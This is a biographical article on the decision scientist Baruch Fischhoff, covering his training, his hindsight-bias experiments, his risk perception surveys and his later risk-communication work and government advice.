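# Baruch Fischhoff: his career in decision science and risk communication

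## Training, posts and public offices

Baruch Fischhoff (born April 21, 1946) is an American psychologist who helped found decision science, also called behavioral decision research, which studies what decisions people face, how they make them and what can help. Most of his work concerns decisions about danger, including risk perception (how people judge the size and character of a danger) and risk communication (giving people the information about dangers and benefits that their decisions need). He has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 1987 and has advised several US government agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

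Fischhoff's training took him through normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories of judgments and decisions, more or less in that order. A normative theory sets out how a consistent person would choose, a descriptive theory how people do choose, and a prescriptive theory what would help them choose better. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making, which he once led, describes its subject as these three kinds of theory.

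### Detroit and Jerusalem

Fischhoff majored in mathematics at Wayne State University in Detroit, with psychology as his second subject, and graduated in 1967. In *Supporting People Facing Difficult Decisions with Baruch Fischhoff*, Marcellus (2025) traces his interest in decisions to a job there as research assistant to Samuel Komorita, who introduced him to mathematical psychology, the attempt to describe behavior with formal models. Komorita was a pioneer of research on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. *Baruch Fischhoff*, Sawicki's (2017) profile in the Polish journal *Decyzje*, reports that Fischhoff worked on game theory as an assistant, then took a course at the University of Michigan, met the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Ward Edwards, and heard about Amos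 Tversky, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

There was not much of a discipline to join. Sarah Lichtenstein, later Fischhoff's colleague, took her doctorate at Michigan under Edwards in 1962. In a 2003 memoir for the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's *Newsletter*, she recalled that her dissertation had just 14 references because so few papers existed. "There wasn't a field," she wrote. Edwards was trying to create one with two literature reviews and, from 1962, an annual conference to which he invited everybody he could think of, most of them strangers to him.

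Fischhoff left for Israel in 1967. The vita on Carnegie Mellon University's *Baruch Fischhoff* page places him on two kibbutzim until 1970, and then in a teaching post at the University of the Negev alongside his studies in Jerusalem. (Sawicki has him moving in 1968 at Tversky's invitation; the vita is more detailed and probably right.)

Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman were then starting their joint work on judgment under uncertainty, which examined how people estimate probabilities without a formula or table of data. They proposed that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that work well much of the time but go wrong in predictable ways. One heuristic, representativeness, is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. In a 1972 paper, they described two hospitals to students, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked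 which would have more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies born were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from the average, but more than half of the students expected no difference. Another heuristic, availability, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People tend to think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words are easier to search by their first letter, but K is more common in third place.

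In both cases the experimenters knew the right answer, from probability theory or from a count, so they could measure the error and infer the shortcut from its direction. Fischhoff learned this method while working as Kahneman's research assistant in 1971 and 1972 and writing his master's thesis under him. The thesis title, *Subjective probability: A judgment of coherence?*, was apparently a play on the title of the hospital paper, *Subjective probability: A judgment of representativeness*.

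Sawicki explains that Kahneman supervised the thesis because Tversky was away in the United States. When Tversky returned, Fischhoff switched to him as adviser and received his doctorate in 1975. That would explain why the vita lists both men as doctoral advisers in one place and only Tversky in another. The dissertation dealt partly with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, credits Fischhoff with the first experiments on it.

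Fischhoff particularly remembered a course Kahneman taught in Jerusalem, in which students applied psychology to social problems. Sawicki reports that Kahneman, at a 2016 session in Fischhoff's honor, recalled him as a student with an unusual gift for finding practical uses for whatever he was researching.

### Eugene

In 1974, a year before receiving his degree, Fischhoff moved to Eugene, Oregon, as a research associate at the Oregon Research Institute, an independent institute of psychologists supported by grants. Lichtenstein had arrived in 1966 to work with Paul Slovic, another of Edwards's students. A five-year grant from the National Institute of Mental Health paid her salary and funded two open research positions.

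Slovic was already working with the economist Howard Kunreuther on a study of why people do or do not buy flood and earthquake insurance. Fischhoff called his part in it "a cameo role" in *Howard Was Always There*, a memorial essay for Kunreuther in The Regulatory Review. He designed some experiments and helped a programmer build a computer game that simulated running a farm, including insurance. The work was still a "brave new world" for someone with his training. The experiments he knew used simple, artificial choices designed to tell one theory from another, whereas Kunreuther's team asked homeowners about their actual houses.

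The project also gave him a use for some theory. Edwards had distinguished several ways of scoring an option, according to whether the numbers come from outside or from the person deciding. Expected value takes both from outside. It multiplies the money at stake in each outcome, $x_i$, by that outcome's observed frequency, $p_i$, and adds up:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Subjective expected utility replaces the frequency with the person's own probability, $s_i$, and the money with its worth to that person, $u(x_i)$:

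$$SEU = \sum_i s_i \, u(x_i)$$

Plain expected utility falls between expected value and subjective expected utility, because it combines outside probabilities with personal values. Suppose a house has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so by expected value any full-cover policy below that price is a good buy. An owner who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 may turn the policy down and still be consistent. The error is then in the owner's belief, which better information might correct. In the essay, Fischhoff recommended the subjective formula chiefly as a common framework in which economists and psychologists can write down the options, beliefs and preferences of everyone involved. He also concluded that researchers must know the premiums, deductibles and flood odds well enough to ask about them, and must check that people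 have understood the question.

Decision Research dates its founding to 1976 and lists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein as its founders, though in September of that year *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1976) still gave their address as the Oregon Research Institute. According to KLCC, Eugene's public radio station, a dozen scientists left the older institute in the late 1970s, and several started their own institutes in the town.

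Decision Research is a nonprofit today, but the vita describes it in Fischhoff's time as "a branch of Perceptronics", a company that did contract work for the military. Much of the early money also came from the military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the 1976 report through a subcontract from another firm, Decisions and Designs. Both firms took part in the agency's Advanced Decision Technology Program, which was meant to give the Department of Defense new methods for making decisions. Under the subcontract, the psychologists produced a review of their whole field, which they published under the report's title in the *Annual Review of Psychology* the following year. Civilian agencies were interested too, and in 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the report that became the book *Acceptable Risk*.

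By then the group had turned toward technology and its dangers. *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* (1976), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, opens with wonder drugs that have side effects and farmers drawn to floodplains by fertile soil. Fischhoff spent much of his time in Eugene surveying how people judge such risks. He was also a visiting professor at the University of Oregon from 1975 to 1987. He spent 1981 to 1983 at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, England, and then at the University of Stockholm.

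### Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon hired Fischhoff in 1987 into two departments, the Department of Social and Decision Sciences and the Department of Engineering and Public Policy. The second is unusual for a psychologist. It is part of the College of Engineering, and its researchers work on policy questions that require technical knowledge but cannot be settled by it alone.

The career of Keith Florig, one of the department's research engineers, illustrates the kind of work done there. Florig told the Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* in 2005 that he had trained in nuclear engineering and worked part-time on a Westinghouse campaign to "bring the truth about nuclear power to the public". In that job he was struck by how much value judgment goes into assessing a technology. He enrolled in the department's doctoral program and studied the policy problems that arose when epidemiologists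 suggested a link between power lines and cancer. By 2005 he was working on official messages for radiological emergencies. He had also recently asked members of the public which precautions they wanted the Postal Service to take against dangerous mail, given that irradiating letters or removing drop boxes would mean spending money and giving up time and some privacy. He counted Fischhoff among his mentors.

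Fischhoff led the development of the university's undergraduate major in decision science, which Rea (2017) describes in *Baruch Fischhoff Elected to National Academy of Sciences* as the first of its kind. In 2016 he moved from Social and Decision Sciences to the Institute for Politics and Strategy, a center for political science, international relations and national security policy. He holds a joint appointment in that institute, now called the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, and in Engineering and Public Policy. He has been Howard Heinz University Professor since 2002.

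### Offices and honors

The dates below follow the vita, apart from the presidency of the Society for Risk Analysis.

| Date | Office or honor |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Early-career award for contributions to psychology, American Psychological Association |
| 1990 | President, Society for Judgment and Decision Making |
| 1991 | Distinguished Achievement Award, Society for Risk Analysis |
| 1993 | Member, National Academy of Medicine |
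| 2003–2009 | Member, Science Advisory Board, Environmental Protection Agency |
| 2004–2005 | President, Society for Risk Analysis |
| 2004–2009 | Member, Science and Technology Advisory Committee, Department of Homeland Security |
| 2005–2009 | Chair, Homeland Security Advisory Committee, Environmental Protection Agency |
| 2007–2011 | Chair, Risk Communication Advisory Committee, FDA |
| 2009–2011 | Chair, National Research Council committee on behavioral and social science for intelligence analysis |
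| 2017 | Member, National Academy of Sciences |
| 2018 | Andrew Carnegie Fellow |
| 2021 | William Procter Prize, Sigma Xi |

The Society for Risk Analysis, a professional society for people who assess, manage and communicate risks, gave Fischhoff its achievement award jointly with Slovic, according to its *Awards and Nominations* page. His vita dates his presidency of the society to 2003, which cannot be right. The first 2004 issue of the society's *RISK newsletter* lists Caron Chess as president and Fischhoff as president-elect, and the last issue that year still lists him as president-elect. His president's columns date from 2005. H. Christopher Frey took office at the annual meeting in December 2005, according to the *RISK newsletter* (2006). Since presidents change over at that meeting, Fischhoff's term must have run from December 2004 to December 2005. The 2003 in the vita is probably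 the year he joined the society's council, which includes the president-elect, the president and the past president.

He used one of those columns, in the third-quarter issue from the Society for Risk Analysis, to defend the public. He wrote that he had been speaking about terrorism to a largely technical audience when a questioner cited the accepted wisdom that people would panic after an attack. Fischhoff had just shown a slide to the contrary. Research on natural disasters and wartime had found panic rare and helpfulness normal, and ordinary citizens often do much of the rescue work before professionals arrive. He feared that officials who believed in panic would spend protective money badly and sideline the citizens they were protecting. The column is brief and cites no studies, but his view is settled. Twenty years later he told Marcellus that he was "an optimist about how well people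 can, and often do, make hard decisions". The popular reputation of Kahneman and Tversky's research would lead one to expect a less optimistic view from their student.

The National Academy of Sciences confirms that he was elected in 2017. It lists human environmental sciences as his primary section and psychology as his secondary one. It also mentions the National Academy of Medicine in its biography of him but gives no year, so the 1993 date comes only from his vita. That academy was then called the Institute of Medicine.

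In November 2007, the FDA named the 15 voting members of its new Risk Communication Advisory Committee. Fischhoff was the committee's first chairman. The only other psychologist on the panel was Ellen Peters of Decision Research, according to the University of Oregon's *Inside Oregon* (2007).

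## Experiments and surveys on hindsight and perceived risk, 1972 to 1987

Fischhoff's dissertation grew out of a complaint by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl. In a 1973 essay, "Why I do not attend case conferences", Meehl grumbled that colleagues who already knew how a case had turned out tended to feel they had seen it coming. An article in Scientific American, *The perils of hindsight judgment*, has Fischhoff coming across the essay in a seminar at the Hebrew University. (The article puts this a few years after publication, which is too late, since he had written up his results by November 1974.)

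In *Hindsight bias*, a short introduction to his papers on the subject, Fischhoff also credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter argued that signs of the Japanese attack had been hidden among irrelevant signals and became obvious only afterwards, when people blamed the naval commander for missing them. Neither author had measured the effect. Fischhoff saw his own contribution as devising tasks that could measure it and separate the bias from what people may actually learn from knowing the outcome.

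### The three experiments

He published the tasks in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a journal on patient safety reprinted in 2003. In the first experiment, students in Jerusalem and Beer Sheba read a passage of roughly 150 words about an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the terrain suited their raids, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients.

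Each passage came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups each read it with a sentence that stated a different outcome as fact, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four outcomes and rated how relevant each fact in the passage was.

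Fischhoff tested two of the four events twice, which gave him 24 comparisons between people who had been told an outcome and people who had not. Being told an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and false reports raised it as much as true ones.

Students who read only the passage gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory. Those who had also read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening, the change is

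$$\frac{0.572/0.428}{0.338/0.662} \approx \frac{1.34}{0.51} \approx 2.6$$

Across the 24 outcomes this ratio averaged 1.96, so being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The ratio tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. Only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

The reports also changed which facts seemed relevant. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who knew no outcome rated it 4.28. Fischhoff called the whole tendency "creeping determinism".

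Fischhoff himself raised the obvious objection that people may simply have learned from the outcome. Someone who knew of four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas, would be right to raise their estimate of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60% after learning that the Gurkhas had won a fifth. Real wars have no such set of matching cases, so nobody can tell from the first experiment how much of the 10.8 points was learning and how much was error.

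The second experiment avoided this problem by changing the question. Eighty statistics students read the passages with an outcome attached, but Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Anything they had learned from the outcome, however legitimately, was therefore irrelevant, and their answers could be compared with the estimates of students who really had not known. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Some of the 94 had not been told the outcome either, and their guesses differed from the real answers by only 3.5 points on average, so guessing what strangers thought was evidently not difficult in itself.

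| Experiment | What students estimated | Reported outcomes that rose | Average rise (points) | British victory, without and with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probability itself | 24 of 24 | 10.8 | 33.8% and 57.2% |
| 2 | What they would have said without the report | 13 of 16 | 9.2 | 29.4% and 29.8% |
| 3 | What uninformed students had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 | 26.4% and 39.4% |

Telling the students to disregard the outcome reduced its effect by only a point or two, which was not statistically significant. The students either did not notice that the report of the outcome had changed their judgment or could not undo the change. Learning cannot explain this failure, although it may still explain part of the rise in the first experiment.

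The Gurkha war, which writers on hindsight often cite, is the weak case among the events Fischhoff tested. In the second experiment, reporting a British victory changed the estimated likelihood of that outcome by less than half a point, and two of the other three reports slightly lowered the estimates for the outcomes they described. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. The experiment's overall result depends on the other events, especially the two psychotherapy cases.

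Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested how people remember their own predictions. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

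Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it. In his account, they reinterpret the facts to suit the outcome, so naturally that they don't notice doing it. He compared working backward from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone could have got lost.

In *Hindsight*, a report for the military agencies funding him, Fischhoff (1974) applied the idea to a local scandal. An Oregon prison warden had given a model prisoner, Carl Bowles, an overnight pass, and Bowles escaped. A newspaper said that Bowles's record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. Fischhoff objected that good behavior in prison had meant something different before the escape, and that a good decision can have a bad outcome. If the warden's critics were right, the only lesson was to deny passes to prisoners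 who are obviously going to escape. A more useful lesson was that prisoners' behavior is hard to predict, and that the pass system should allow for this.

### Fifty years of hindsight research

Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers by 2012, according to Roese and Vohs (2012) in *Hindsight Bias*. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in another overview titled *Hindsight Bias*, cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) covered 95 studies and found an average difference, $d$, of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are fairly close, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a $d$ of about 0.35.

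A $d$ of 0.39 is a modest effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, it means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not know it. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. In Fischhoff's first experiment, it was slightly over 70%.

Direct repetitions of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average $d$ of 0.60. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, also examined whether depressive symptoms alter the bias, and both count as failures. Two failures do little to weaken the evidence from hundreds of positive findings in other settings, but they and the Gurkha figures suggest that the original design is less dependable than its fame implies.

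Fischhoff's larger claim, that hindsight bias keeps people from learning from experience, has weaker support. Some psychologists argue the reverse, that the bias is a by-product of memory updating itself with new information, which is generally useful. Blank and colleagues found surprisingly little research directly on the question. Roese and Vohs argue that whether people should use new information depends on the time they are judging. A doctor should use today's X-ray to treat a patient today, but not to judge what a colleague ought to have seen last year.

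In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff notes that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real settings, and that it causes trouble in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation, court cases and safety engineering. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. In 1974 he had written that "a surprise-free past may well portend a surprise-full future". He repeats the line in the 2025 article, but says only that this could happen "in the extreme".

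### How safe is safe enough?

In the hindsight experiments, Fischhoff could check one group's answers against another's. No such check exists for the question he studied in Eugene, how much risk from a technology people should accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed an answer in 1969. He assumed that society had already reached, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, accident and economic statistics reveal what people find acceptable. This method became known as revealed preference.

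Starr concluded from such data that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives.

Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted that tolerating a danger is evidence of accepting it. People may live with a danger because they have never heard of it or cannot escape it. The researchers decided to ask people instead. "How safe is safe enough?" (1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs, reported a psychometric survey, in which people rate many hazards on the same scales so that researchers can look for patterns. The participants, 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters,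 a civic group, and their spouses, considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power.

In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey and described its tasks in detail. Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky as the lowest item. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be. For an item that should be safer, dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk, so an item with a risk of 60 that should be three times safer has an acceptable risk of 20.

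Half of these judgments called for more safety, and only 10% allowed for more risk. Perceived risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already balanced the two correctly. Acceptable risk did rise with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Starr was therefore right that people tolerate more danger from things they value, though not about how strong the relationship is.

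Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far personal skill can control it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
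- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings were correlated. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces groups of related scales with a few underlying factors, and found that two factors were enough. They called the first *dread risk*, which is high for hazards that provoke visceral fear, kill many people at once and are usually fatal. They called the second *unknown risk*, which is high for hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Voluntariness, which was central to Starr's account, was one characteristic among several.

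Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013. They found the same two factors, and the rank order of the 30 risks had barely changed (its correlation with the 1978 order was 0.83). But acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit at all, as it had in the 1978 survey's answer to the question in its title.

### Laypeople and experts

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the risk ratings of League members, students and business club members with those of professional risk experts. The experts' ratings followed each hazard's annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of League members and students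 almost perfectly.

The gap was clearest for nuclear power. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it much lower. Its average ratings were at or near the bad end of every scale. Laypeople did not think it killed many people in an ordinary year, but almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. An official reactor study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

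*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein from the early 1980s, concluded that some conflicts between experts and the public may come from different definitions of risk. This explanation is reasonable for hazards like surgery or swimming, but it only partly explains the conflict over nuclear power, where the two sides also disagreed about a factual question, the size of the worst possible accident.

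The two factors also helped explain why some accidents matter far more than their death tolls suggest. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time but transformed the nuclear industry. For each of 30 hazards, the team asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. Dread and unknown risk together predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.92. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a small reactor accident suggests to them that nobody fully understands the technology.

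### Averages and individuals

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the surveys ignored the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas thought the real argument was about the legitimacy of institutions and the fair distribution of hazards, and that risk research was a tool in that argument. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle everything, and can be used to challenge official assumptions as well as to support them.

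A more technical objection concerns the two factors. The team averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard and compared the 30 averages. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the pattern might describe hazards without describing how any individual thinks. For example, dreaded hazards might get high risk ratings on average even if the people who dread nuclear power most are not the ones who think it riskiest.

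The team checked this by analyzing 95 laypeople's ratings one hazard at a time. Perceived risk and the wish to reduce it correlated at 0.81 across hazards, but at an average of only 0.43 across people judging the same hazard. Within a single hazard, six of the nine characteristics, including voluntariness, were essentially unrelated to perceived risk. Dread and deadliness were more strongly related to it, but only for some hazards. The team called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, which seems about right. They also noted that such correlations will be low when people agree about a hazard, as they do about bicycles, or when they fill in the scales carelessly.

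Fischhoff returned to the problem two decades later as third author on *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005). The team collected new data, asking 125 laypeople to rate 83 hazards to the environment on subsets of 39 attributes. The average ratings yielded six factors instead of two. The number of factors evidently depends on which hazards and attributes researchers choose.

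A later study in Santiago, Chile, *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (2007), used their approach to separate two choices that earlier critics had mixed together: whether to analyze averages or individual answers, and whether to explain why nuclear power gets higher ratings than bicycles or why one person rates nuclear power higher than another does. The factors explained less with individual answers than with averages, and less about differences between people than about differences between hazards. The two reductions were similar in size. The critics therefore had a point, because although the factors are a good guide to which technologies will alarm the public, they are less useful for predicting who will be alarmed.

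### *Acceptable Risk*

Regulators could not decide which risks to allow just by knowing exactly what people fear. Fischhoff addressed this problem in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), written with Lichtenstein, Slovic, Stephen Derby and Ralph Keeney. The book compares three approaches to deciding how safe is safe enough.

Professional judgment leaves the decision to technical experts, such as the engineers who design a dam. They know the dam best, but in choosing a safety margin they also decide how much money a life downstream is worth, and their training gives them no special authority on that. Bootstrapping, as in Starr's method, uses the risks society has lived with as the standard for new ones. It requires judging that the past balance of risks and benefits was good, including for people who bore the risks without sharing the benefits. Formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis, breaks a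 decision into parts, puts numbers on them and combines them by an explicit rule. This makes the values easier to see, but somebody still has to choose what to count and how much weight to give it.

Fischhoff and his coauthors also objected to the phrase "acceptable risk" because people accept options, which bring benefits and costs as well as risks. A drug with a serious side effect may be acceptable when it is the only treatment and unacceptable once a safer one appears, though its risk has not changed.

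Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope soon showed how far values reach into the measurement of risk. Slovic and colleagues describe their index for energy technologies, which scores each technology on several components, $x_i$, such as deaths among workers, deaths among the public and dread, and adds them up with weights, $w_i$:

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose one technology scores 80 for deaths and 20 for dread, and another scores 30 for deaths and 90 for dread. With weights of 0.8 on deaths and 0.2 on dread, the first is riskier, by 68 to 42. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second is riskier, by 72 to 38. Better accident statistics could correct the scores but not determine the weights.

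## Interviews, trials and advice to government at Carnegie Mellon

The surveys in Eugene recorded how people rated hazards but not how they thought the hazards worked, which anyone writing a warning needs to know. Fischhoff got a chance to study this in 1987, the year he moved to Pittsburgh. Morgan (2016), in *A few remarks on Baruch*, recalls that people in government, industry and universities had been calling for better risk communication since the early 1980s, but that nobody had done the studies needed to learn how to produce it. The National Science Foundation asked for proposals. Granger Morgan, founding head of the Department of Engineering and Public Policy, wrote the winning one with Fischhoff and the economist Lester Lave.

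At the time, a health or safety specialist usually decided what people should know, and a communications expert packaged it. Neither found out what the audience already believed or which facts its decisions depended on. The team replaced this practice with the mental models approach, which Morgan, Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out in *Risk Communication* (2002). A mental model is a person's own picture of how a hazard arises and what controls it. Researchers draw an expert model of the hazard, interview lay people, survey a larger group, draft a message and test it. Early applications included radon in homes and climate change. Morgan calls the work "an engineering enterprise" at heart, because the team judged it by whether the messages worked better than those written the old way.

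### From interviews to a video

One of the most thoroughly tested applications is a video about sexually transmitted infections for adolescent girls. *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* (2015), by Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, describes how they and Fischhoff made it.

They first brought together experts on sexual health and adolescence to draw the expert model, a diagram in which points stand for the factors that affect a risk and arrows show which factors influence which. Other experts review the diagram, and the team revises it until it fairly summarizes the science.

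The interviews begin with general requests such as "tell me about…", and the interviewer asks people to elaborate on whatever they say. The interviewer raises topics from the expert model only when this produces nothing new, since mentioning them earlier could suggest ideas to people. Coders then divide each transcript into single thoughts and match them to the diagram. A thought that fits nowhere may be a misconception, or it may be a concern or fact that the experts overlooked, in which case the team corrects the expert model.

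Coding is slow, so the number of interviews matters. If a share $q$ of the audience holds a belief and would mention it when interviewed, the chance of hearing it at least once in $n$ interviews is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 15 interviews, the chance that at least one interviewee holds a given belief is 79% if one person in ten holds it and 26% if one in fifty does. Downs and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 interviews bring out 70 to 90% of the ideas a larger group would mention. That is too few interviews to show how common each belief is, so the approach includes a survey with wording taken from the interviews.

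The interviews for the video revealed problems that a biology lesson would not have addressed. Most of the young women could not identify where in an encounter they might have chosen differently, and felt they had little power even when they saw a choice. Many agonized over whether an act was "safe" or "risky" instead of comparing risks. Some saw no point in condoms because condoms do not eliminate the risk. The women knew a fair amount about HIV, but tended to rely on that knowledge when asked about another infection.

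The team designed the video around these gaps. Each story has four "choice points", such as a suggestion to go somewhere alone, where the viewer decides what the character does next. When the viewer chooses a way out, the video pauses for 30 seconds so that she can rehearse what she would say. The video shows condoms on a scale from lower to higher risk. The section on infections distinguishes viruses from bacteria to give viewers a framework for understanding diseases they have not heard of.

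### Two trials of the video

In *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (2004), Downs, Murray and colleagues tested an interactive video on 300 girls from urban areas. They randomly assigned each girl to the video, a book with the same content or commercially available brochures, and repeated the material after one, three and six months. Girls who got the video were significantly more likely than the others to report abstinence in the first three months, and they reported fewer condom failures in the next three. At six months, they were less likely to report having been diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease. Laboratory tests also found less chlamydia in the video group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

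The 2015 article makes a bolder claim in its abstract, that the video reduced chlamydia infection, although the researchers acknowledge in the text that the trial was too small to settle this. In a follow-up analysis, they found the clearest drop in infections, by more than half, among African American participants. These girls had mostly chosen the story about a steady boyfriend, apparently because its actors were African American, so the effect of the story is hard to separate from that of the viewer's background. The trial is also an imperfect test of the mental models approach. The book had the same content as the video, so any advantage the video had over it came from the format rather than from what the interviews had revealed.

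Even so, the video was one of only five programs for adolescents that a federal review found to reduce sexually transmitted infections. The review covered 452 evaluations and found good evidence of benefit for 31 programs.

The team remade the video in 2011 as *Seventeen Days*, with six stories, so that African American, Hispanic and white characters each appeared with a boyfriend and with a new partner. A much larger trial followed at 20 clinics in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, with a video on safe driving as the control. According to the HHS Office of Population Affairs (2020), the trial mainly tested whether *Seventeen Days* led to safer behavior six months later. Safer behavior meant abstinence, or no vaginal sex without a condom, during the previous three months.

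The researchers randomly assigned 1,317 sexually active girls and young women, but only 674 answered the six-month survey. Those offered *Seventeen Days* knew slightly more about condoms (an average score of 3.76 against 3.64) and felt slightly more confident about using them. Their reported sexual behavior did not differ significantly from the control group's. Many participants had watched less of the video than planned, which may explain the result but is also a weakness in a video designed to work without a teacher. The evidence that the video changes behavior is therefore weaker than it was after the first trial.

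### Advising the FDA

Much of Fischhoff's advice to government concerned how agencies should find out what people know and value. In the 1990s, he and Morgan worked on risk ranking, which means deciding which dangers an agency should tackle first. The Environmental Protection Agency had ranked its own problems in 1986 and then supported about 50 local and regional projects in which experts and lay people ranked risks together. Morgan admired these projects but thought their methods were entirely improvised. He, Fischhoff and their colleagues developed a procedure in which people compare standard summary sheets, one for each risk. The sheets describe each risk partly in terms taken from the psychometric surveys, so that people can consider qualities like dread as well as deaths.

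Fischhoff also chaired the FDA's Risk Communication Advisory Committee for its first four years. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA Appoints Risk Communication Advisory Committee* (2007), the agency chose the members from more than 225 nominees to advise it on better ways of telling health professionals and the public about the risks and benefits of the products it regulates.

Nancy Ostrove, a former director for risk communication at the FDA, described the committee in an interview for the agency's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2013). The Institute of Medicine had recommended such a committee in a report on drug safety, and Congress later wrote it into law. Its members included psychologists, marketers and medical experts. It also included representatives of patients and consumers, because Ostrove did not want academics guessing what the public thought. Staff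 from different parts of the agency brought the committee their communication problems and got advice.

Ostrove had in mind problems like the government's warning about mercury in fish, which told pregnant women to avoid a few species. She suspected that many women did not distinguish between species and gave up fish altogether, losing fatty acids that a fetus needs. She admitted that this was her own view and not a published finding. But someone trained in mental models would look for this kind of problem, where an accurate message misleads readers because they think about the subject differently from its writers.

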